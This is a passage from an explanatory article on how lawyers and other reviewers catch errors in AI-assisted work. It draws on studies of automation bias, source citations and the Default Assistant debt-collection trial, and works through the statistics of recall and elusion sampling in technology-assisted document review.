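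Checking only the answers a model seems unsure about saves effort but can miss errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, on 6.7%. A reviewer who skipped the confident answers would have missed all of these errors, although the models' confidence may have been inflated by instructions to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict.

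### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If an AI-assisted memo contains 200 claims and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors leaves six in the memo, and one who catches 80% leaves two. Review therefore raises the memo's accuracy from 95% to 97% or 99%, but even one remaining error, such as a wrong date, can decide a case. If the reviewer catches each error independently, the chance of finding all ten at an 80% catch rate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A 90% chance of an error-free memo would require a catch rate of about 99%.

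Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find a target learn to stop looking sooner.

The time checking takes makes this worse. If each check takes two minutes and catches any error present, a reviewer spends 40 minutes per error found when 5% of claims are wrong, and 200 minutes when 1% are. An undetected error may cost the client far more than 200 minutes of a lawyer's time, but the reviewer has to spend the time now, while the harm usually comes later and falls on someone else.

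A more accurate tool will usually leave fewer errors in the finished work, though the improvement will be smaller than its error rate suggests. On Wolfe's figures, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and three in 1,000 images containing 10. Reviewers of good tools probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants in laboratory studies, who had regular reminders that the tool could be wrong. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12% of events and the AI in the maze study on 20%.

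### Forming a view first

One remedy is to make reviewers think about the question before they see the AI's answer, or at least before they accept it. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one design, participants decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

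The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, people working without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and the AI's wrong one 64% of the time. With cognitive forcing, those figures were 27% and 48%. Forcing recovered some of the lost accuracy, but people still did much worse than without AI.

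The benefit was less clear for the complete decision, which also included choosing a replacement. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a compulsory pause.

Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 200 claims would add only 100 minutes to a review, whereas forming an independent view of each, at three minutes per claim, would take ten hours. By then the reviewer would have largely done the work that the tool was supposed to save. It makes more sense to form independent views only of the few claims that decide the matter, such as the date of the last payment.

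Forensic science has rules for the order in which examiners see evidence. An examiner who has already studied a suspect's fingerprint is more likely to find its features in a smudged print from a crime scene. In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards, within limits, but must record any change.

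The lawyer would search the debt file for evidence of the last payment, write down the date and page number, and only then open the tool's answer. The note "14 March 2021, page 31" would conflict with the tool's answer of 2022, and the lawyer would have to resolve the conflict. This order can expose an omission that rereading page 2 would not reveal, but it depends on the lawyer searching the file properly. It also does not prevent the lawyer from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, as the lawyer in the invented table did six times after deciding first.

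### AI as a second reader

The AI can also start work after the human has finished. Breast screening is a natural place to test this, because two radiologists read every mammogram in many European programmes. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Karin Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) covered 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the images separately, and cases flagged by any of them went to a discussion. One radiologist with the AI detected 261 cancers, while the two radiologists detected 250.

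In legal research, a lawyer would write a note first and then ask a tool which authorities the note had missed. With this order, the lawyer is no worse off than without the tool if it overlooks a controlling case, and can look up any case it suggests to see whether it is real and relevant. However, the lawyer saves no time on the first draft and spends extra time on the suggestions. The method isn't feasible for several hundred thousand emails, because people can't read them all first.

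The result can be very different when the reader sees the AI's opinion at the start. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms next to a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

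Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Dratsch and colleagues may have chosen harder images for the wrong suggestions than for the right ones, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts.

Expertise probably protects lawyers most where it makes checking easy. An experienced litigator knows immediately that a complaint contains only allegations and that a payment record must exist, but has no such advantage when a tool summarises an unfamiliar area of foreign law.

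### Making reviewers accountable

The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed, so lawyers may not be immune just because they answer for what they sign. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more. This may only mean that careful people both feel responsible and check more.

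Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who did not. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A firm might therefore get better checking from its reviewers by holding them accountable for the accuracy of each claim rather than for finishing on time.

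The threat of punishment alone may not change much. Of the 380 Indian law students whom John and colleagues surveyed, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt-of-court consequences. Yet students who had never come across a fabricated citation rated how often they verified the AI's citations at an average of only 2.8 out of 5. Holding reviewers accountable takes no extra time, but any benefit has to come from additional checking, which they must be given time to do.

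### Training and warnings

Skitka describes a second experiment, with 144 students, that compared several remedies. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also received an explanation of errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some worked in pairs.

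Only the explanation of the two kinds of error made a significant difference. Students who learned that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, a catch rate of 36%. Those who learned that they must verify followed 3.31 (45%), and those who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 (57%). In the memo with ten wrong claims, a rise from 36% to 57% would leave about four errors instead of six. The lesson is given once, before the work begins, so it is one of the easiest remedies to apply. But it had no effect on how many unannounced events the students missed.

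The constant "Verify" label had no effect on either kind of error. This suggests that the standard notice under a chatbot's reply that it can make mistakes may not help either, although Skitka did not test chatbots. Adding a second person also made no difference. However, the co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result may apply to a supervising partner who reads a colleague's memo between other tasks, but it is weak evidence about a second reviewer with nothing else to do.

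Encountering errors may teach people more than instructions do. In John and colleagues' survey, students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own verification at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had not rated theirs at 2.8. The causation could run the other way, because people who check more citations will find more fake ones. The students may also have overrated their diligence. Still, a training session in which lawyers discover that they have just accepted a false citation seems more likely to change their habits than a warning to be careful.

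### Planted errors

An organisation can produce such experiences by planting errors in the work that reviewers check. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener whether they spotted them. Planting errors makes mistakes less rare, gives reviewers prompt feedback, and lets the organisation measure the catch rate, which is otherwise hard to know because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed.

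Suppose a colleague adds ten false claims to the 200-claim memo and keeps a list of them. The reviewer finds four of the ten, which suggests a catch rate of 40%. If the reviewer also found four real errors, the memo had an estimated 4/0.4, or 10, real errors, of which an estimated six remain.

The estimate is rough. Finding four planted errors out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate of about 12% to 74%, so between one and 29 errors could remain. Combining the results of many memos would narrow the range. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer may easily spot an absurd date and still miss a real case that does not support the claim. To test for omissions, the colleague would have to delete correct material, such as the paragraph about page 31, and see whether the reviewer notices.

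Preparing ten convincing errors could easily take an hour or more, so a firm would probably test only a sample of its memos. Any planted error that the reviewer misses stays in the memo, so the colleague has to use the list to remove all the planted errors before the memo leaves the office.

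## Does showing the source help reviewers catch errors?

Researchers can also use planted errors to test whether a visible source helps people reject wrong answers. Experiments so far suggest that the source helps when people read it and it plainly conflicts with the answer. When the source appears to agree with a wrong answer, as page 2 does in the debt file, showing it may do more harm than good. In ordinary use, people seem to leave most sources unopened.

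### Passages, full documents and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of support for checking an AI's answers. They recruited 162 members of the US public online and gave each 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each answer filled in a field such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false versions that the researchers had asked a model to write. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

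A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked because their wording best matched the AI's answer. The rest read a language model's explanation of the answer and could not see the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
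| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Take 100 answers in the full-article group, 30 of them wrong. The 85.7 right judgements consist of correct answers that participants accepted and wrong answers that they caught. The 71.5 acceptances consist of the same correct answers plus the wrong ones that participants missed. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 14.2, so participants caught 14.2 more wrong answers than they missed. Since the two add up to 30, they caught (30 + 14.2)/2 = 22.1, or 74% of the wrong answers. The general formula is:

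catch rate = ½ × (1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.30)

The catch rate is therefore ½ × (1 + 0.184/0.30), or 81%, for the passages and ½ × (1 − 0.057/0.30), or about 40%, for the explanations. These rates are approximate because 30% was the average share of wrong answers, but if a group's true share was 27% or 33%, its catch rate would change by less than four percentage points.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who read explanations missed 18 of every 30 wrong answers but hardly ever rejected a correct one. People who saw passages missed six of every 30 but wrongly rejected 11 of the 70 correct answers. For a lawyer, rejecting a correct answer is usually much less serious than accepting a wrong one. Rechecking a correct payment date takes a few minutes with the file, while accepting a wrong one can lose the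 client the case.

The explanations also saved less time than they seemed to. The group that saw them spent 25.4 seconds per answer, or about 209 seconds for every error it caught. The group with the full article spent about 207 seconds per error caught, and the group with passages spent about 136. These figures are rough, because the reported times cover only the answers that people judged correctly. The explanations group missed most of the errors, but its average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, the same as in the passages group, and it trusted the AI that had written the answers more than either of the other groups did.

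Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other two groups. They report no significance test comparing passages with full articles, so the seven-point lead for passages may be due to chance.

The 40% is probably lower than a neutral explanation would produce. The researchers had asked the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it often argued for false answers, although it sometimes explained why they were wrong. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they mistook one-sided arguments for impartial checks. A lawyer can easily make the same mistake by asking a chatbot why the creditor sued in time instead of whether it did. One alternative is to ask for arguments for and against the answer, which Irons and colleagues think may reduce over-reliance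 but not eliminate it.

The 81%, on the other hand, is probably too high for an error like the one in the debt file. The false answers had little basis in the articles. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, for example, and probably no paragraph supported that. The search program looked for text that resembled the AI's answer. In the debt file, though, it would look for a last payment on 14 March 2022 and return page 2, which matches the tool's answer.

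Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, because three paragraphs may not contain everything that belongs in a list. People with passages also accepted fewer of these answers than people with the full article, perhaps because they preferred to reject what they could not confirm. A lawyer who checks a list of possible defences against three extracts may likewise be unable to confirm every item.

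The participants were not professionals and had no stake in the answers, and the articles were far shorter and easier than a court file. The catch rates also cover only work by people who appeared to use the support, because Irons and colleagues excluded the rest. They dropped an article's answers if the participant never opened the article or, in the other two groups, opened the support for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced participants who lost two or more of their three articles this way.

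### Answers with and without sources

Everyone in the CSIRO experiment had some kind of support, whereas *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without sources. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable links, and each participant saw different combinations. The explanations and links came from real ChatGPT and Perplexity output.

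Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. This is the best evidence that a source can itself help people reject errors, because the researchers decided which answers had links. But the questions were general knowledge, and a web page on a factual question is usually easier to interpret than a bundle of pleadings and exhibits. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the experiment, people who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer, but some still followed wrong answers.

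Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. This happened in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. A tool could apply this by showing conflicting evidence side by side. For example, page 2 looks convincing alone, but a reader who sees it next to page 31 will see two different dates for the same payment.

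Law students seem to benefit more from highlighting in the original document than from a summary of it. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting of the original text. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, possibly because a careful student with a summary still has to read the full complaint. But these results do not show that highlighting helped students catch more errors, or that they noticed when the software highlighted the wrong sentence.

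### The Default Assistant

The experiment closest to the debt file used real collection cases. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so in most of the others only the court will notice that a creditor sued too late. Its staff receive as many as 30,000 default-judgment requests each year, and research attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case verifying more than a dozen legal requirements.

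Worledge and colleagues, a Stanford team working with the court's judges and attorneys, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed after the time limit or missing evidence. In another 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32%, the creditor should have had to correct its papers first.

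The Default Assistant checks each case against seven requirements, most of which consist of several smaller questions. For each question, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with numbered citations. The user can read the quotation beneath the explanation, open the PDF page with the passage highlighted, and then record their own decision.

The team tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training by a court attorney and others, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. All the students had the case files and the same checklist, and one of the two groups, chosen at random, also had the assistant's recommendations and citations. Each group produced 204 case reviews. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority view of three trained research assistants.

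On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on it. The gains varied considerably.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
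| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of companies that bought the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy were statistically significant. To check these requirements, the reviewer has to search many pages of exhibits for a specific fact, and a citation eliminates much of that search. The students hardly improved at comparing the request with the complaint, which means looking at two known places.

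Students with the assistant did not catch many more defective claims. The payment date or time limit was defective in 32 of the 204 reviews. Students working alone rejected 29 of these, and students with the assistant rejected 31. Most of the improvement came from sound claims. On the published figures, students working alone wrongly rejected about 42 of them, compared with about 23 for students with the assistant. Those working alone had probably missed a payment record somewhere in the exhibits that the assistant's citation helped the others find. This is a real benefit, but it is different from catching a wrong recommendation. The largest apparent rise in detection was in matching the request to the complaint, from 11 to 17 of 18 defects, but Worledge and colleagues caution that it reflects only one or two cases.

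The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. But for most requirements, students followed a wrong recommendation in a few cases where students working alone had reached the right decision. The assistant was right about 93% of the time, so only about 100 of its more than 1,400 recommendations were wrong, too few for firm conclusions about any one requirement.

The trial can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them. Students with the assistant were on average only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone. They might have scored much the same by accepting uncited recommendations, or the citations might have allowed them to correct the assistant's mistakes.

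The results may also differ in a working court. The students were new to the task, but they had an explicit checklist and more than twice the time of the court's attorneys. They were also much stricter than the court, which had rejected none of 92 sampled requests on the audited requirements, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The assistant might therefore help the court's staff find more defects than it helped the students find. But people who use it daily for months may come to accept its recommendations too readily. The team is planning a year-long study at the court.

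### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues looked more closely at how people react to citations. They recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

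The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The physicians did not do better than the tool alone, which was right on about 86% of the questions in the pool that the researchers drew from. The students in the debt-collection trial, by contrast, slightly outperformed their assistant.

The cases that matter most for catching errors are those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. There were 48 of them, and the results depended heavily on how the physician had rated the citations:

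- When no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, or 92%.
- When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, or 34.8%.

The groups were small. If one more physician in the second group had kept the right answer, that group's rate would have risen by more than four points. The 95% confidence intervals, 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

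It is also an association, because the researchers did not decide which wrong answers had convincing citations. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was starting to doubt their own answer may have read the passage more generously, in which case the doubt would explain both the rating and the change of mind. The instructions asked physicians to rate support separately from correctness, but people can't always do that. Differences between the questions may also have contributed, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one is harder to reject and easier to support with a plausible passage.

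The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most raters judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they judged that none did. Following supported answers is therefore a good policy on average, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers that look supported. Weak citations were also a problem when CORA was right. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted CORA's correct one in 93 of 121 cases when a citation seemed to support it, but in only 17 of 50 when none did.

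Having to rate every passage before continuing probably made the physicians more careful than they would be in a clinic. They also had to commit to an answer first, a remedy discussed in the previous section, but still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. Nobody gave a final answer without seeing citations, so the study cannot show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations, the AI's answer or a second look at the question.

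Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would answer more of this question. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, match only its topic, or contradict it, and would leave some answers without a citation. For the debt file, one group of lawyers might see the answer "in time" with page 2, another with page 31, another with an irrelevant letter, and the last with no citation. Comparing the first and last groups would show whether a genuine but misleading quotation makes lawyers worse at rejecting the answer.

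### How often people open sources

The physicians had to look at the citations, but most users of AI tools do not have to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The instructions did not mention references. Participants used ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, hovering over about 22% of them to see a preview and clicking on about 12%. Participants still gave most of the chatbots satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

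This preliminary study had very few participants and used chatbots from mid-2025. The questions covered general topics, such as why leaves change colour, so the students may have recognised some answers as correct. Cursor movements are also an imperfect measure of attention, because people can read a source's name without moving the cursor to it. Still, the students' only task was to judge whether the answers were accurate. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with AI search in which participants also rarely clicked on the links.

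Readers rarely checked sources before chatbots either. According to *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), readers clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of visits to pages with references, and 93% of the 24 million web addresses cited in English Wikipedia received no clicks in a month. This is weak evidence about professional review, since someone who looks up a film on Wikipedia has no duty to check it. But it shows that publishers cannot assume readers will use references just because they are there.

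In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. These self-reports are consistent with the low click rates, because someone who opens one source in ten does check some of the time.

Biswas and Lin's large collection of chats did not record clicks, but it did show how people replied. People were 1.73 times as likely to question an answer rather than go along with it when it contained a written web address, and 1.86 times as likely to dispute it rather than go along. Links may encourage people to check, or chatbots may supply more links on subjects people already argue about.

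None of these figures comes from practising lawyers, who have stronger reasons to open a source than students or Wikipedia readers. But the effect of leaving sources closed can still be estimated. If a reviewer opens the passages behind 12% of answers and catches 81% of the errors in those answers but none in the rest, the overall catch rate is 0.12 × 0.81, or about 10%. If the reviewer opens half of them, it is about 40%. Reviewers will notice some errors without opening anything, so these estimates are somewhat too low. Even so, a reviewer who reads every source moderately well will usually catch more errors than one who reads only a few perfectly.

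Showing a source may influence people even if they don't open it, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, so nobody could follow a link. Some of the wrong answers were potentially dangerous, such as one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. Answers with source icons scored 3.79, which was not significantly higher than the other versions. This suggests that icons alone do little to raise or lower how accurate an answer seems, though the experiment didn't measure whether people would have acted on the answers. However, Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly selected citations raised people's trust in an answer.

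### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The Stanford and dermatology studies report higher overall accuracy, while the CSIRO experiment reports that explanations made people miss errors. Both can be true, because overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI in the CSIRO experiment had been right 93% of the time, like the Default Assistant, instead of 70%, and people had still caught the same share of wrong answers and rejected the same share of right ones. The explanation group would then have judged 94% of answers correctly, against 90% with the full article and 84% with the passages. Explanations would have looked like the best form of support, even though people who read them still missed 60% of the errors. In practice, the shares would probably change as errors became rarer, but a study of an accurate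 tool can easily report a gain in accuracy even when users catch few of the tool's mistakes.

The errors were also different. Irons and colleagues used invented answers that a reader could refute from the article. CORA's errors were real, and its search had already gathered passages on the same disease or drug. In almost half of the cases where a physician had been right and CORA wrong, the physician thought a citation supported CORA. Legal work probably includes both kinds of error. A reviewer who opens the page will easily see that a tool invented a payment, but will not easily notice that it relied on a creditor's allegation.

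The studies also gave people different reasons to read the sources. The physicians had to rate the sources before they could continue, and the CSIRO results exclude people who ignored them. Kim and colleagues let participants choose whether to open the links and still found that links helped, which suggests that enough participants used them. But if a law firm installs a tool with citations and gives no instructions, its staff may read the sources more like the undergraduates did than like the physicians did.

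Another difference is how much of the reasoning the AI does for the reader. Irons and colleagues cite older research on automation that found people usually benefit when a machine gathers information but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision. Their own results fit this, since the explanations, unlike the passages, gave the reader a judgement. The Default Assistant is a partial exception, because the students corrected most of its mistakes even though it recommended a decision as well as finding the evidence. However, they could open the full file and had just spent more than an hour learning the requirements, whereas the CSIRO participants who read explanations had no document to compare them with.

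In the debt file, the highlighted sentence on page 2 would probably help a lawyer catch an invented date, but not the actual error. The software would help more if it searched the file for every record of a payment, without using the tool's answer as the search term, and showed page 31 beside page 2. The lawyer would then see two dates and have to decide which one the evidence supports.

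## Checking a large document review by sampling

A lawyer can read the whole debt file and find page 31, but nobody can read several hundred thousand emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), the people responsible for the review instead read random samples and use them to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. Lawyers now check language models the same way.

Most of the practice comes from US litigation, where each side must hand over the documents the other has validly requested. Lawyers call these "responsive", but the sampling arithmetic is the same for any definition of relevance.

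### Training software on human decisions

In July 2026, the parties to a Massachusetts antitrust case, *In re Zelis Repricing*, agreed on a detailed procedure for technology-assisted review (TAR) and attached it to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The procedure covers two versions of TAR.

The older version trains the software first and then lets it classify the collection:

1. Lawyers who know the case code 2,000 random documents. The software never trains on this control set, so they can use it to test the software's predictions.
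2. They code at least 1,750 other random documents, called the seed set, and the software learns from these.
3. They code further batches to improve the software, and compare its predictions with the control set between rounds.
4. They stop training when the software finds at least 70% of the relevant documents and at least 60% of the documents it selects are relevant.

In the newer version, continuous active learning, the software ranks the collection, reviewers read the highest-ranked documents, and the software uses their decisions to re-rank the rest. There is no separate training phase. Reviewers find relevant documents quickly at first, then less often. Under the *Zelis* procedure, they may stop only when no more than 10% to 15% of the documents in the last three or four batches, which must total at least 1,000 documents, are relevant.

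A low yield shows that the software is running out of documents it ranks as likely to be relevant, but not how many relevant documents it has ranked near the bottom because they look unlike the others. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) therefore recommends stopping rules based on random samples when a legal dispute requires a statistical guarantee.

The *Zelis* parties also agreed on a final test of this kind. A lawyer codes 2,000 documents in one mixed set: 400 that the review found relevant, 400 that people read and rejected, and 1,200 that the software excluded and nobody read. The lawyer does not know which group a document came from or how anyone coded it before, so earlier decisions can't influence the new ones. The test includes rejected documents because human reviewers also miss relevant ones. If reviewers had rejected 10,000 documents and the lawyer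 found 20 of the 400 sampled to be relevant, the estimate of missed documents would rise by 500.

If the test puts recall below 70%, the reviewers have to continue reviewing and then repeat the test. This is sensible, but a team that repeats the test often enough may eventually pass by luck, so it should keep the failed results as well.

### Instructing a language model

A language model can classify documents without coded examples. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 preprint, describes giving GPT-4 the kind of written instructions lawyers already prepare for human reviewers. A review of this type usually has six steps.

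1. **Instructions.** Lawyers describe the dispute and define what counts as relevant.
2. **Test set.** People code a sample, run the model on it and revise the instructions where the two disagree. They need a fresh sample for the final test, because instructions adjusted to fit one set of documents may work less well on others.
3. **Run.** The model receives the text of each document and returns a decision. Relativity aiR, a widely discussed product, also gives a reason and quotes the passages behind it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. It then argues against its own decision, as Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, explain.
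4. **Human coding of samples.** People code random documents from those the model selected and those it set aside, preferably without seeing its decisions.
5. **Correction.** If the model has misunderstood something, lawyers change the instructions and run it again.
6. **Stopping.** The model classifies the whole collection at once, so there is no falling yield to watch. The team stops when a fresh sample shows that the result is good enough.

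A trained classifier repeats the mistakes of the people who coded its examples, while a prompted model repeats any mistake in its instructions. If a reviewer tells the model to find emails about "pricing" but the sales team always wrote "the numbers", the model may exclude thousands of relevant emails for the same reason.

Neither kind of software can classify text it cannot read. The *Zelis* parties agreed that people would review audio, video and badly scanned documents, or that the producing party would identify the documents it considered unsuitable for either method.

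### Recall, precision and elusion

Three ratios describe the result:

- recall = relevant documents selected ÷ all relevant documents in the collection
- precision = relevant documents selected ÷ all documents selected
- elusion rate = relevant documents set aside ÷ all documents set aside

Suppose a system selects 12,000 of 100,000 documents, and 80% of the selected documents are relevant. Reviewers then draw a random sample of 1,500 from the 88,000 documents the system did not select, and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate in the sample is 15/1,500, or 1%, which suggests that the system missed about 880 relevant documents.

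| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 9,600 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Set aside (estimated) | 880 | 87,120 | 88,000 |
| Total | 10,480 | 89,520 | 100,000 |

Precision is 9,600/12,000, or 80%, and recall is 9,600/10,480, or about 92%.

Another random sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents instead of 15. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the elusion rate of about 0.56% to 1.64%, or roughly 490 to 1,450 missed documents. Recall is then between 87%, or 9,600/(9,600 + 1,450), and 95%, or 9,600/(9,600 + 490). If reviewers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would include the true rate.

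The calculation treats the 80% precision as exact, although it would normally come from a sample too. This matters little here, because recall would still be between 91% and 92% if the true precision were 76% or 84%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the documents set aside, because each one in the sample represents about 59 in the collection.

An elusion rate can look reassuring when recall is poor, so a limit on elusion means little unless the parties also know how many relevant documents the system found. In July 2026, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, agreed that elusion in a language-model review should not exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the example above, 3% would mean 2,640 missed documents and a recall of 78%. In a collection where only 0.6% of the documents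 are relevant, a system that selected nothing would meet this limit, with an elusion rate of 0.6% and a recall of zero.

Measuring recall also takes a larger sample when relevant documents are rare. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules*, estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires a simple random sample that contains about 385 relevant documents. That would mean sampling about 3,700 documents from the example collection, or about 64,000 if only 0.6% of the collection were relevant.

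The estimate also covers only the documents that went into the review, and parties often use search terms to reduce the collection first. If the search terms kept 80% of the relevant documents and the system found 92% of those, the whole process found about 74%. A party that reports only the 92% leaves out the relevant documents lost to the search terms, which are most of the ones missed.

### A clean sample and a missing document

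If the sample of 1,500 had contained no relevant documents, the system could still have missed some. With an elusion rate of p, the chance of drawing only irrelevant documents is about (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, or 176 documents in 88,000. The reviewers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the system missed no more than about 176 documents and that recall was at least 98%.

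A shortcut for this calculation, often called the rule of three, is to divide three by the sample size. The usual reference is a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites. A clean sample of 300 documents gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, which in the example would still allow for 880 missed documents.

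Even very high recall can't show that the system found one particular document. Suppose a single email among the 88,000 proves that a company knew about a defect. A sample of 1,500 has a 1.7% chance of including it. Recall also gives this email the same weight as a routine meeting invitation. The decisive document may be harder to find than most, because people writing about something they want to hide tend to avoid the obvious words.

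Reviewers therefore need to look at what the missed documents contain as well as how many there are. The *Zelis* parties agreed that reaching 70% recall would not settle whether the review was adequate, and that they would consider whether the missed documents were new and important or merely duplicates. If one of the 15 relevant documents in the example revealed an unknown meeting, the lawyers should search all 88,000 for that date and those participants. They should also search directly for any document they have reason to believe exists, as the debtor's lawyer would for a payment record.

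### How good are human reviewers?

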